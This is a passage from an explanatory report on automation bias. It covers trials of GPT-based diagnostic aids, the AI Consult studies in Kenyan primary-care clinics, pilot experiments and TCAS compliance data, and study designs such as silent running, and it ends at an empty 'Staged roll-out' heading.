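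In a newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 physicians access to ChatGPT-5.1 and planted errors in three of six cases. Nudges meant to discourage physicians from following wrong advice raised their scores by 7.6 points. The trial does not test whether newer models are safer, because the researchers chose the error rate, as in the experiments on images.

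### Cases from published puzzles

Researchers also need cases with a known answer, and published diagnostic puzzles are a convenient source. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2026 experiment that used cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge, a series of picture puzzles for doctors. The researchers chose these cases because experts had curated them and other studies of language models had often used them.

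A good diagnostic puzzle has one defensible answer and enough clues to reach it. Editors have reason to prefer instructive or unusual diseases, so a model that suggests rare diseases may do better on puzzles than it would in a clinic. Suppose a disease is the answer to 20% of puzzles with a certain symptom but affects one in 1,000 clinic patients with that symptom. A clue with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of the disease to 83% in the puzzle and 2% in the clinic. A suggestion that is often correct in the experiment could therefore lead to many unnecessary tests in practice.

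The model may also have seen the puzzle and its answer during training. The researchers consider this unlikely to explain their results, because GPT-4 made frequent errors. They mainly studied how the format of an explanation affects physicians, and they compared formats within the groups that had AI. Memorized answers would affect that comparison less than a comparison with physicians working alone.

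Goh and colleagues avoided the problem by using unpublished cases, but four physicians still selected the six cases from a collection of 105, leaving out simple cases and extremely rare diseases. They also replaced terms that would have given the answer away with plain descriptions, such as a "purple, red, lacy rash". Six such cases cannot represent general medicine, and as with the complex sepsis cases described earlier, the result provides little evidence about ordinary cases.

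### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who treat patients without a doctor present after three years of training and a year's internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinicians' work during the visit. The authors include employees of Penda and OpenAI, and OpenAI funded the study.

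When clinicians finish a section of the electronic record, such as the history, diagnosis or medication, the software automatically sends the notes to the model. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears on the screen, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

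The researchers randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, from late January to mid-April 2025. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", checking their notes without displaying anything. The paper reports 39,849 visits in total, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly selected visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table gives results for the main period, from March onwards. The error rates are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and the expected number of errors prevented per year.

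| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9% to 40.5%) |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0% to 18.8%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

These are substantial improvements, but the raters saw only what clinicians had written. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with AI and 490 without it. A clinician who examined the patient properly but wrote little could be rated poorly, and the tool could improve that rating by prompting a fuller note. Some of the reduction in errors may therefore come from better records rather than better care.

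Pairs of raters also agreed on whether a visit contained an error only slightly more often than by chance. Like mistakes by an expert panel, such disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller, but it cannot correct a bias that all raters share in favour of longer notes.

### Changes during the roll-out

The version in this study resulted from earlier trials in the clinics. With a previous version, clinicians had to click a button to request feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Penda then made the checks automatic, but at first they ran only when the patient was about to go to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to change it, so Penda moved the checks earlier.

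Other problems appeared only when many clinicians used the tool at once. Advice arrived too late, and Penda had to rewrite the software to bring the average delay below three seconds. Penda also reduced the number of red alerts for missing details of the history, and stopped the model from asking for tests that the clinics could not provide.

At first, clinicians who could see the AI's alerts ended 35–40% of visits with at least one red alert still active, about the same share as in the group whose clinicians could not see them. Penda responded with coaching from colleagues, discussion of real cases and individual reports comparing clinicians with their peers. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with AI, while it stayed around 40% in the other group.

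The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% in the main period. Korom and colleagues interpret this difference as evidence that the coaching worked. It is suggestive, but the confidence intervals overlap, and clinicians also had faster software and more practice in the later period. For errors in choosing tests, the reduction was slightly larger in the first month.

Clinicians may also have learned from the tool. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians in the AI group could have learned to treat patients better, to write notes that were less likely to get a red response, or both.

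Patients did not clearly benefit. In calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered these questions. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also an unreliable sign of how good their care had been. They were less likely to do so if a rater judged the clinic's medicines inappropriate (7.9%) than if the medicines were judged appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that some patients were satisfied because they received the medicine they wanted.

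The safety reports included one death in each group. In both cases, AI Consult had produced red alerts that could have led to better care. Shadow mode had hidden them from one clinician, and it is unclear whether the other saw them, because alerts were not yet displaying reliably. The reports identified no patient whom the tool's advice had directly harmed.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

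A second study at Penda measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre, which supported the trial, calls it one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves patient outcomes.

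The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and events such as a missed diagnosis or death. An expert panel decided which cases counted as failures, without knowing whether the clinician had AI.

Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither the raw nor the adjusted result is clear evidence of an effect, but it is unusual for adjustment to reverse the direction of a difference.

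The likely reason is that the two groups of patients were spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, for example, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Suppose AI reduces failures from 4% to 3% at one clinic and from 1% to 0.75% at another. If 70% of the AI group but only 30% of the control group attend the first clinic, the overall failure rate is 2.3% with AI and 1.9% without it, even though AI helped at both.

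The adjusted result is therefore more informative than the raw percentages, though it depends on a statistical model. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but each clinic's estimate was very imprecise. The trial's overall result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions about how much patients of the same clinician resemble each other, a trial of this size would detect a fall from 2% to 1.5% only about one time in three. The result makes a very large benefit unlikely, but a smaller one could still be valuable across hundreds of thousands of visits.

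As in the earlier study, clinicians with AI wrote better records. In a review of 2,000 visits, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and an appropriate treatment plan were each about 1.7 times those of clinicians without AI. But measures of specific decisions did not show the same improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% received correct antibiotic treatment (including no antibiotic when none was needed) with AI and 46% without it. With only 315 patients, this comparison cannot rule out an improvement, but it is another reason not to treat better records as proof of better care.

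Some clinicians in the control group may also have used AI Consult before, since the trial began four days after the first study ended. If they learned from it, as Korom and colleagues' results suggest, their patients would have benefited too, and the trial would underestimate the tool's effect.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that AI Consult prompted a clinical officer to go back and examine an infant's heart. She heard a sign of a possible defect, which a specialist later confirmed, and said she would have missed it on any other day. A vignette could not show this kind of help, because the written case would have supplied the finding. One case does not show how often such help occurs.

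### Comparing the two kinds of evidence

The vignette trials and the Kenyan studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect the result.

| Study | Outcome | Model | When advice appears | Use of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Reasoning score | GPT-4 | When the physician asks | All 22 physicians with surviving transcripts used it |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | Reasoning score | Custom GPT-4 | At a fixed point in each case | Part of the procedure |
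| *NEJM AI* trial of planted errors | Reasoning score | GPT-4o, with altered advice in one group | When the physician asks | About 70% consulted it |
| Korom and colleagues | Errors in visit records | GPT-4o | Automatically | Visits ending with a red alert fell to 20%, against 40% in shadow mode |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Treatment failure | GPT-4o | Automatically | Clinicians followed 20% of reviewed red alerts fully and 57% partly |

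The studies appear to conflict partly because they measured different outcomes. Better reasoning scores and visit records are intermediate results, and patients can recover after poor care or get worse after good care. AI could therefore improve clinicians' written decisions, as it did in both Kenyan studies, but affect patients too little for a trial of 9,691 people to detect. Vignette trials cannot test this, because no patient receives the treatment.

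Automatic advice reaches clinicians who would never ask for it, but they may not act on it. In Agweyu and colleagues' trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians did not follow 23% of the alerts at all. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas Korom and colleagues' main results came from a period of active coaching. This might explain part of the difference between the studies, although they also measured different outcomes.

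The panel rated 4% of the red alerts as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate, whereas Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half their cases. The two figures measure different things, since the panel did not look for problems that the model had failed to flag. But a clinician at Penda would have received harmful advice much less often than a participant in that experiment, and so would have had less reason to distrust the tool.

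Newer models cannot account for the difference between the two Kenyan studies, since both used GPT-4o in almost the same tool and the same network of clinics. The use of an older model is also a poor explanation for the small effect that Goh and colleagues found, because GPT-4 alone scored 92% on their cases. The difficulty was in using the model to improve physicians' answers.

A comparison of Goh and colleagues' trial with the Kenyan studies, however, cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the setting. The Kenyan studies used a newer model, gave advice automatically, and involved less highly trained clinicians and ordinary patients. The *NEJM AI* trial used GPT-4o, as the Kenyan studies did, but its researchers altered the advice, so the two sets of results are still not comparable.

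It is also unclear how much the newest models would change the results in clinics. Most of GPT-4o's red alerts were already appropriate, so a better model could not improve them much. It might catch problems that GPT-4o missed or give fewer unnecessary warnings. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time, not a fixed estimate of what language models can do.

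Agweyu and colleagues cite two other randomised trials from 2026 in working health services. One is of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary to specialist care, and the other is of a chatbot for primary care developed with the local community. These trials cannot replace a vignette trial of advice to physicians or a trial of automatic alerts, because they study different uses of a language model.

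None of these studies tested the same clinicians, with the same model and the same kinds of patients, both on written cases and in a clinic. Language-model advice therefore has no equivalent of the mammography studies that estimated a laboratory effect, and there is no reliable figure for converting a gain on written cases into a gain in practice.

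## Pilots and automation in experiments, simulators and airline operations

Psychologists were testing how people respond to wrong computer advice in simulated cockpits about two decades before the radiologist experiments described earlier. Aviation also has an unusual record of everyday behaviour, because radar data show how pilots respond to automated collision warnings on ordinary flights. The people studied range from students at desktop computers to airline crews in service.

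### Students with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. It reported that participants without the computer outperformed those who had it. The participants were 80 student volunteers on a basic flight simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). But Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, gives fuller results for what appears to be the same experiment, and these show that the computer improved performance overall.

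Each student completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. They also had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. For half the students, the aid announced events and told them what to do, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the map and gauges were always right.

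Aviation researchers divide automation bias into omission errors (missing something the aid did not flag) and commission errors (following a wrong instruction from the aid).

| Average per student | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| Omission errors on the 6 unannounced events | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| Commission errors on the 6 wrong instructions | Not possible | 3.9 |
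| Correct responses on all 100 events | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3% for students without it. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six.

The error-rate formula used earlier for radiology explains how the aid could cause so many errors and still help overall. The aid raised accuracy by about 13 points when it was right and lowered it by about 52 points when it was wrong. Because it was wrong on only 12% of events, the net gain was 5 points. If students had kept responding in the same way, the gain would have disappeared if the aid had been wrong on about 20% of events.

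The loss of 52 points may be an overestimate. The published averages imply that students without the aid got full marks on the six events where the aid's instruction was wrong, probably because they had no instruction to resist.

Students who felt they could leave the monitoring to the aid made more errors of both kinds. This suggests that they had stopped checking the gauges, but they might instead have checked them and trusted the computer more. Skitka tested this by giving 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which of two engines had failed. These students knew exactly how reliable each source was, which is the kind of information Hullman and colleagues say participants need. The students usually chose the more reliable source and, on average, showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen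 mainly because people do not look at the other instruments.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reviews experiments that mostly support this explanation. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system, and between 21% and 75% of them followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Most of those who followed it had not checked all the information they needed. But the results also suggest that some people look at contradictory information without taking it in, or see it and discount it. Making the instruments easier to check would therefore prevent some commission errors but not all.

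### Professional pilots and two-person crews

Kathleen Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues also studied professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays. They flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to report a problem or reported one wrongly. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors.

However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only in a later analysis, and they could not randomly assign a sense of responsibility. Careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, so the result does not show that encouraging this feeling would prevent errors.

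Pilots also tended to "remember" signs of a problem that they expected to see but that were not there. Researchers who ask pilots why they followed wrong advice may therefore hear about evidence that never existed. The same could happen when doctors explain their decisions after an experiment.

An experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001), which Manzey and colleagues summarise, gives a clearer estimate of how much advice helps and harms because it included pilots without an aid. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or its tail, and the two require different responses. Pilots made considerably more correct decisions than unaided pilots when the aid was accurate, but fewer when it was wrong. They often followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only described where the ice was.

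Professionals therefore make these errors too. The experiments do not show whether they make fewer of them than students do, because the two groups did different tasks.

Airliners normally have two pilots, so Skitka tested whether a second person would prevent errors. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and the rest worked in pairs. One student in each pair flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped with monitoring and did multiplication problems to represent a co-pilot's other work.

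Having a partner did not significantly affect either kind of error. Students missed an average of 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. The experiment was large enough to detect an improvement of that size, so the partners were probably not independent checks. Both watched the same screen and used the same aid, and one of them was busy with arithmetic.

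Skitka also compared three kinds of training. Students made an average of 3.8 commission errors when told they could verify the aid's instructions, 3.3 when told they must verify them, and 2.6 when the researchers explained the two kinds of error and how to avoid them. Only the explanation significantly reduced commission errors, and it did not reduce omission errors. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction did not help.

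A related NASA study with professional two-person crews also found errors of omission and commission, but it did not include pilots flying alone, so it cannot show whether the second pilot prevented any errors.

### Expecting something to go wrong

Pilots who enter a simulator for a test have good reason to expect an emergency. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams used a realistic Boeing 747 simulator to examine how much this expectation matters. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), all 18 active 747 pilots did very well when the emergencies matched those they had practised in training, but when emergencies surprised them, pilots had substantial difficulty applying the procedures they had learned.

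A predictable simulator test can therefore overestimate how well pilots would handle the same emergency in flight. A more realistic simulator does not solve this problem if the pilot still knows which emergency is coming. *Negative transfer of training*, a simulator study of stall recovery training, similarly suggests that practising stalls at one's own pace may prepare pilots poorly for a sudden one.

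Researchers can hide the purpose of an experiment to reduce this expectation. Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, told 20 licensed pilots that they were evaluating the realism of a simulated light aircraft. The experiment actually tested whether pilots would notice a gradual problem sooner when flying by hand or on autopilot, which can hide such a problem by correcting for it.

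Each pilot experienced a gradual engine failure and a build-up of ice, once under manual control and once on autopilot. The pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds either way. They noticed the ice after an average of 70 seconds under manual control and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058).

Eight of the 20 pilots on autopilot, but only two under manual control, noticed the effect of the ice only when the aircraft began to stall, which is more worrying than the averages suggest. The engine failure changed a display reading, but the ice did not. With the autopilot on, the main clue to the ice was the movement of the control column, which pilots could feel if they had their hands on it.

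Two of the 13 pilots with their hands on the column noticed the problem only after the stall began, compared with six of the other seven. This fits some airlines' advice to keep hands near the controls at low altitude. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, so those who held the column may have been more attentive in other ways.

The cover story probably only partly worked. Before the experiment, the researchers had pilots practise calling out failures and asked them to mention anything unusual. They also added four distraction flights, but two of these had faults of their own, so pilots had a problem on six of eight flights. On airline flights, where problems are much rarer, pilots might take longer to notice the ice, though flying a familiar aircraft could help them notice it sooner.

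### AI advice on where to land

If a passenger becomes seriously ill or an airport closes, pilots may have to divert to another airport. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested software that helps pilots make diversion decisions. They recruited 32 professional pilots from four German airlines and had each fly part of three simulated Airbus A320 flights.

All the pilots had a table of nearby airports with information such as weather, runways and remaining fuel. The researchers assigned eight pilots to each of four versions. One version had only the table. Another recommended up to three airports when an emergency occurred. A third made no recommendations but continuously highlighted possible problems at each airport, even during normal flight. The fourth combined highlights during normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

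The advice came from a scoring formula that the researchers had adjusted by hand, not from machine learning. The flights came in a fixed order that gave pilots reason to trust the advice. On the first flight, an engine failed and the software recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a good choice that 30 of the 32 pilots made. On the second, a passenger had a heart attack and 31 pilots chose Casablanca. Nearly all the pilots without AI chose the same airports, so the advice could have changed few of these decisions.

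On the third flight, Hamburg airport had closed and the software recommended nearby Hanover. The software did not consider that many other aircraft would also divert there. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as relying too much on the software if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
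| Continuous highlights | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Recommendations alone led significantly more pilots to overlook the traffic than the table did (p = 0.02), which is good evidence that a recommendation can mislead pilots. The size of this effect is very uncertain because each group had eight pilots. The differences among the three AI versions could easily be due to chance, so the evidence that continuous highlights are safer is weak.

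The highlights could also mislead. The software marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin. Some pilots found the red hard to ignore, even though they thought the runways were safe.

The AI saved time in one of the three emergencies. After the engine failure, pilots with any of the AI versions decided 85 to 119 seconds sooner, on average, than those with only the table, although the result for recommendations alone was less certain (p = 0.066). These times do not show how much time the system would save compared with a current cockpit, because even the version without AI collected information that pilots now must gather from several places. Of the 32 pilots, 30 said that this overview was the system's greatest benefit.

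The simulation lacked some of the maps and performance calculators that pilots normally use. Zhang and colleagues think this made little difference, because pilots could find much of what they needed in other ways. The absence of a second pilot may matter more. A second pilot could mention the traffic at Hanover, or could also accept the recommendation.

Pilots also did not have to carry out their decisions. A real crew would have to contact air traffic control before landing at Hanover and would probably learn that the airport was filling up. The researchers told only the pilots who raised the subject. A mistake made in the simulator might therefore have caused a delay on a real flight rather than a bad final decision, as it might for doctors who can order another test.

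### Collision warnings in service

The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, if a collision seems possible, issues a resolution advisory telling pilots to change their vertical path. An advisory to climb or descend typically requires a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2022), from the European air traffic management organisation EUROCONTROL, describes TCAS as a last resort whose full benefit depends on accurate and prompt responses.

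Pilots in service often fall short of this. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's going on up there?* used radar data from nine million flight hours and found that pilots followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, they either did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by pilots' and air traffic controllers' associations, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34%.

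Part of the problem is that pilots respond slowly. The full report, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), separately examined advisories that lasted at least 8, 12 and 16 seconds. Compliance was markedly better among those lasting at least 12 seconds, but pilots still flew almost a third of them incorrectly.

More time did not improve compliance with every kind of advisory. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reports that compliance with instructions to climb or descend never exceeded 30%, however long the instructions lasted. About half the pilots did not reach the required vertical speed, even though the researchers allowed a generous margin.

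These percentages depend heavily on what counts as compliance. Earlier radar studies estimated that pilots in the United States followed 41% of instructions to climb and 59% of instructions to descend, and that pilots in Europe followed 59% of both kinds combined. According to a EUROCONTROL summary, answers from 3,800 pilots surveyed by EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA implied that they had not followed 15% of advisories. SKYbrary's *TCAS RA Survey* notes that earlier estimates ranged from 1% to 35%.

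Pilots could have answered the survey honestly and still produced a figure of 15%, compared with 58% in the radar data. A pilot who climbed too gently may remember following the advisory, while the radar analysis would count the climb as a failure. The survey also relied on volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in collision avoidance. Even so, the gap is a reason for caution about any study that relies on experts' own accounts of how they use automation.

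Some pilots also ignore advisories deliberately. In the survey, the main reason, accounting for 45% of the advisories not followed, was that the pilots could see the other aircraft. Airlines in the United States allow this if the crew can be sure of keeping a safe distance. Many advisories occur during normal, safe manoeuvres, so pilots may learn to doubt them, as radiologists may have done with computer-aided detection.

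Radar data cannot show how often the pilots were right to ignore TCAS. According to SKYbrary's *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, the analysis did not examine their reasons. EUROCONTROL also told FlightGlobal that the study was "not well placed" to determine whether incorrect responses had reduced safety, although it assumed that they could leave a collision unresolved.

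Even so, these data are hard to reconcile with a general claim that people trust automation too much. Students followed most of the wrong instructions from an experimental aid, while airline pilots failed to follow many instructions that their procedures required them to follow. The tasks differ too much to attribute this difference to the laboratory setting alone. To measure a laboratory effect, researchers would need to compare how the same pilots respond to similar advisories in a simulator and on airline flights.

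The survey suggests that the kind of simulator training matters. According to EUROCONTROL, regular training with realistic scenarios that pilots do not know about in advance makes them less likely to ignore an advisory. But SKYbrary reports that training includes some of the more demanding advisories, in which the aircraft has to cross another aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

Manufacturers can also change the automation itself. Airbus describes one function that reduces the number of advisories in busy airspace and another that helps crews fly the required manoeuvre. An experiment on trust in advice could miss the practical problems these functions address. For example, a pilot may accept an instruction but carry it out too slowly or too weakly.

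### What could differ between pilots and clinicians

Clinicians and pilots use automation under very different conditions. The table gives the likely effect of each difference on how often pilots follow wrong advice, compared with clinicians.

| Condition in aviation | Likely effect on following wrong advice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some decisions take seconds | More often | Zhang and colleagues used emergencies of different urgency, but did not vary urgency separately |
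| Mistakes can become obvious quickly | Less often | Manzey and colleagues tested experience of failures, not the speed of feedback |
| Pilots train regularly in simulators | Less often, if training includes surprises | Skitka tested training with students |
| Procedures may require compliance | More often | No direct test in these studies |
| Two pilots work together | Less often, if they check independently | Skitka found no benefit among students |
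| Serious failures are rare | More often | No test at realistic failure rates in these studies |
| Pilots share the danger | Less often | Skitka varied risk only in written scenarios |

People under time pressure have less opportunity to check advice. In the medical emergency scenario in Zhang and colleagues' study, many pilots looked closely at only the first airport on the list. But the recommendation that most often misled pilots came when they had plenty of time, so time pressure cannot be the only reason they were misled. A radiologist in an experiment without a time limit may be misled for the same reason as a pilot who is in no hurry.

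Feedback should make pilots more careful, because an aircraft that starts to stall shows a problem within minutes, while a missed cancer may remain hidden for years. Manzey and colleagues found that experiencing a failure of the aid had a stronger effect than experiencing it working reliably, but they used a simulated control-room task. Some feedback in aviation is also less clear, since a crew that follows a TCAS advisory may never learn whether the aircraft would have collided without it. SKYbrary reports a recommendation that crews receive feedback on their responses from recorded flight data.

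Rare failures have the opposite effect, because pilots have fewer chances to learn that the automation can be wrong. If a system fails once in 10,000 flights, researchers would need 20 pilots to fly 500 flights each to expect a single failure. They therefore have to make failures more common in experiments, just as they add cancers to a set of mammograms. Clinicians may encounter mistakes much more often, on about 4% of screening mammograms by the earlier estimate.

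Regular training may protect pilots better than a single 20-hour course protected physicians, who remained vulnerable to flawed advice. Students in Skitka's study made fewer commission errors after learning about that kind of error, but no fewer omission errors. It is unclear whether repeated practice with unexpected failures would reduce both kinds of error among pilots or doctors.

A radiologist usually decides how much weight to give an AI's output, whereas pilots have little time to evaluate a TCAS advisory, so procedures generally require them to follow it. If a pilot follows a wrong advisory, the cause may be a failure of the system or the procedure rather than automation bias. The rate at which radiologists accept wrong advice is therefore a poor guide to how pilots will respond to TCAS.

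A second pilot resembles the second radiologist in double reading only if both pilots reach their conclusions independently. But they share a cockpit, divide the work and may hear the same advice at the same time. Skitka's experiment is a reason not to assume that two people will catch twice as many mistakes, but students doing arithmetic may not represent trained co-pilots well.

Personal danger should give pilots a strong reason to check advice, but it does not ensure that they respond correctly to TCAS. Simulators cannot reproduce this danger. In Skitka's engine scenario, students made similar choices whether the nearest airport was close or far, but nobody's life depended on those choices.

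## Study designs that come closer to practice

Researchers can use designs that fall between a fully artificial experiment and a large trial in working clinics. They can remove some of an experiment's simplifications while keeping part of its control, or run an AI in a clinic before anyone acts on its advice. Each step towards practice usually takes more time or money, or makes it harder to tell what caused the result.

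### What laboratory experiments do well

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing and hold everything else constant. Gaube and colleagues gave participants identical advice and changed only its stated source, so any difference between the groups had to come from the label or from chance. By contrast, a trial of a whole workflow, such as MASAI, cannot show which part of the workflow caused the result.

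Experiments also let many people judge the same case. In a clinic, one radiologist may find more cancers than another because her patients' cancers were easier to see. If both read the same images, differences between their patients can't explain the result.

Experiments are also the safest way to study dangerous errors. The AI in the Swedish screening data missed 31% of cancers. At seven cancers per 1,000 women, researchers would need about 46,000 women to observe 100 cancers that it missed. If it misled radiologists as much as the AI in Taib and colleagues' experiment, where sensitivity for such cancers fell by 32 percentage points, radiologists would overlook about 32 of those 100 cancers because of the AI. Taib and colleagues collected 140 readings of this kind from ten radiologists and 14 old cases, without putting any patient at risk.

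### Why critics want more realistic experiments

Critics argue that an experiment can leave out so much of a clinician's work that no later correction can make up for what is missing. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) criticize research, including their own earlier work, that judges medical AI mainly by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task.

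Laboratory experiments can miss four aspects of how clinicians use AI. Clinicians may follow part of a recommendation, but many experiments record only whether they accepted or rejected it. Experiments usually show the advice while the clinician is deciding, but in a hospital it may arrive after the clinician has placed the order. The AI's task may be only a small part of what the clinician is trying to achieve, so a wrong diagnosis from the AI could still prompt a useful test or an earlier follow-up appointment. Clinicians may also find uses for an AI that the experiment does not measure, such as explaining a decision to a colleague.

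Reweighting cannot solve these problems because it only changes how much each recorded decision counts and cannot add decisions that participants never had the chance to make.

Turchi, Mikhaylova and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological Validity Missing in AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Research*, found that their own experiment lacked ecological validity, the degree to which findings reflect real-world conditions. Ten dental specialists diagnosed mouth lesions from images with an AI's help, using two versions of the screen. In interviews, the specialists said the task was unlike their work. They would normally see the patient and consider age, smoking and dental braces. They would consult an AI mainly about complex or ambiguous cases, not about one case after another. They also cared about confidence and the risk of a wrong diagnosis, which a simple accuracy score leaves out.

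These interviews are good evidence that the experiment differed from practice, but not good evidence of how much that difference affected the results. Turchi and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that long, uninterrupted series of decisions encourage people to rely too much on AI. If so, experiments may exaggerate overreliance, but ten interviews cannot establish that.

*Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes two patients, one getting worse and the other recovering, whose measurements are identical at one point. An AI given only those measurements will make the same prediction for both, although one will soon need critical care and the other is ready to go home. A doctor given a vignette that describes only that moment can't tell the two patients apart either.

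Researchers can address some of these limits by supplying the patient's history, describing several days instead of one moment, or letting participants order tests. In the sepsis experiment, for example, a long list of treatments let physicians modify the AI's advice. But no experiment on old cases can make a participant responsible for a patient, and few last long enough to show how people work after months with an AI.

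### Sampling cases with known weights

The simplest way to avoid choosing cases is to include every consecutive patient, but this requires a very large number of patients when a disease is rare. Stratified sampling requires fewer patients. Researchers divide the cases in a clinic or programme into groups and randomly draw a known share of each.

Suppose 100,000 women attended screening, of whom 700 had cancer. Researchers sample 350 of the women with cancer and 993 of the 99,300 without it. Each sampled woman with cancer then represents two women in the programme, and each without it represents 100. If an AI prevents ten false alarms in the sample, it would prevent an estimated 1,000 in the programme.

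This is more reliable than reweighting a set that researchers chose for another purpose. Every woman had a known chance of selection, so the design excluded no type of case, and researchers don't have to guess how common each type is.

The estimate is less precise, though, because a single false alarm in the sample changes it by 100. Some bias also remains. Cancer is present in 26% of the sample, so readers may still lower their threshold, and they still know they are in an experiment.

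### Hidden test cases and silent running

Researchers can remove the artificial setting by hiding test cases in routine work, as Evans and colleagues did. This also keeps prevalence close to normal. To study an AI aid, researchers could include cases where its advice is wrong and intercept the clinician's report before anyone acts on it.

Inserting invented cases into clinicians' routine work takes time. Evans and colleagues needed nine months to insert theirs. The hospital has to create convincing records, and clinicians spend time on invented patients that they could have spent on real ones. The researchers still choose the cases, and clinicians who find out about the tests may become suspicious of anything unusual. The method works best for images, because doctors can't examine an invented patient in person.

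In silent running, like the shadow mode at Penda Health, an AI processes live cases but clinicians do not see its output. Researchers can measure its accuracy on the patients and data it will encounter in practice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) point out in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* that researchers can also record what the AI would have recommended to clinicians working without it.

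Running a model silently on live cases can reveal problems that are hidden in old data. Sokol and colleagues note that developers often assume a test result is available when staff take the sample, although the laboratory may report it much later. A model that looks accurate on such data is using results it would not yet have on live cases.

Silent running's main limitation is that it cannot show how clinicians would respond to the advice. It may also leave the AI's accuracy uncertain, because patients flagged only by the AI may never have the tests that would show whether it was right. Silent running raises an ethical problem too, because the AI may produce a correct warning that nobody sees.

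### Staged roll-out

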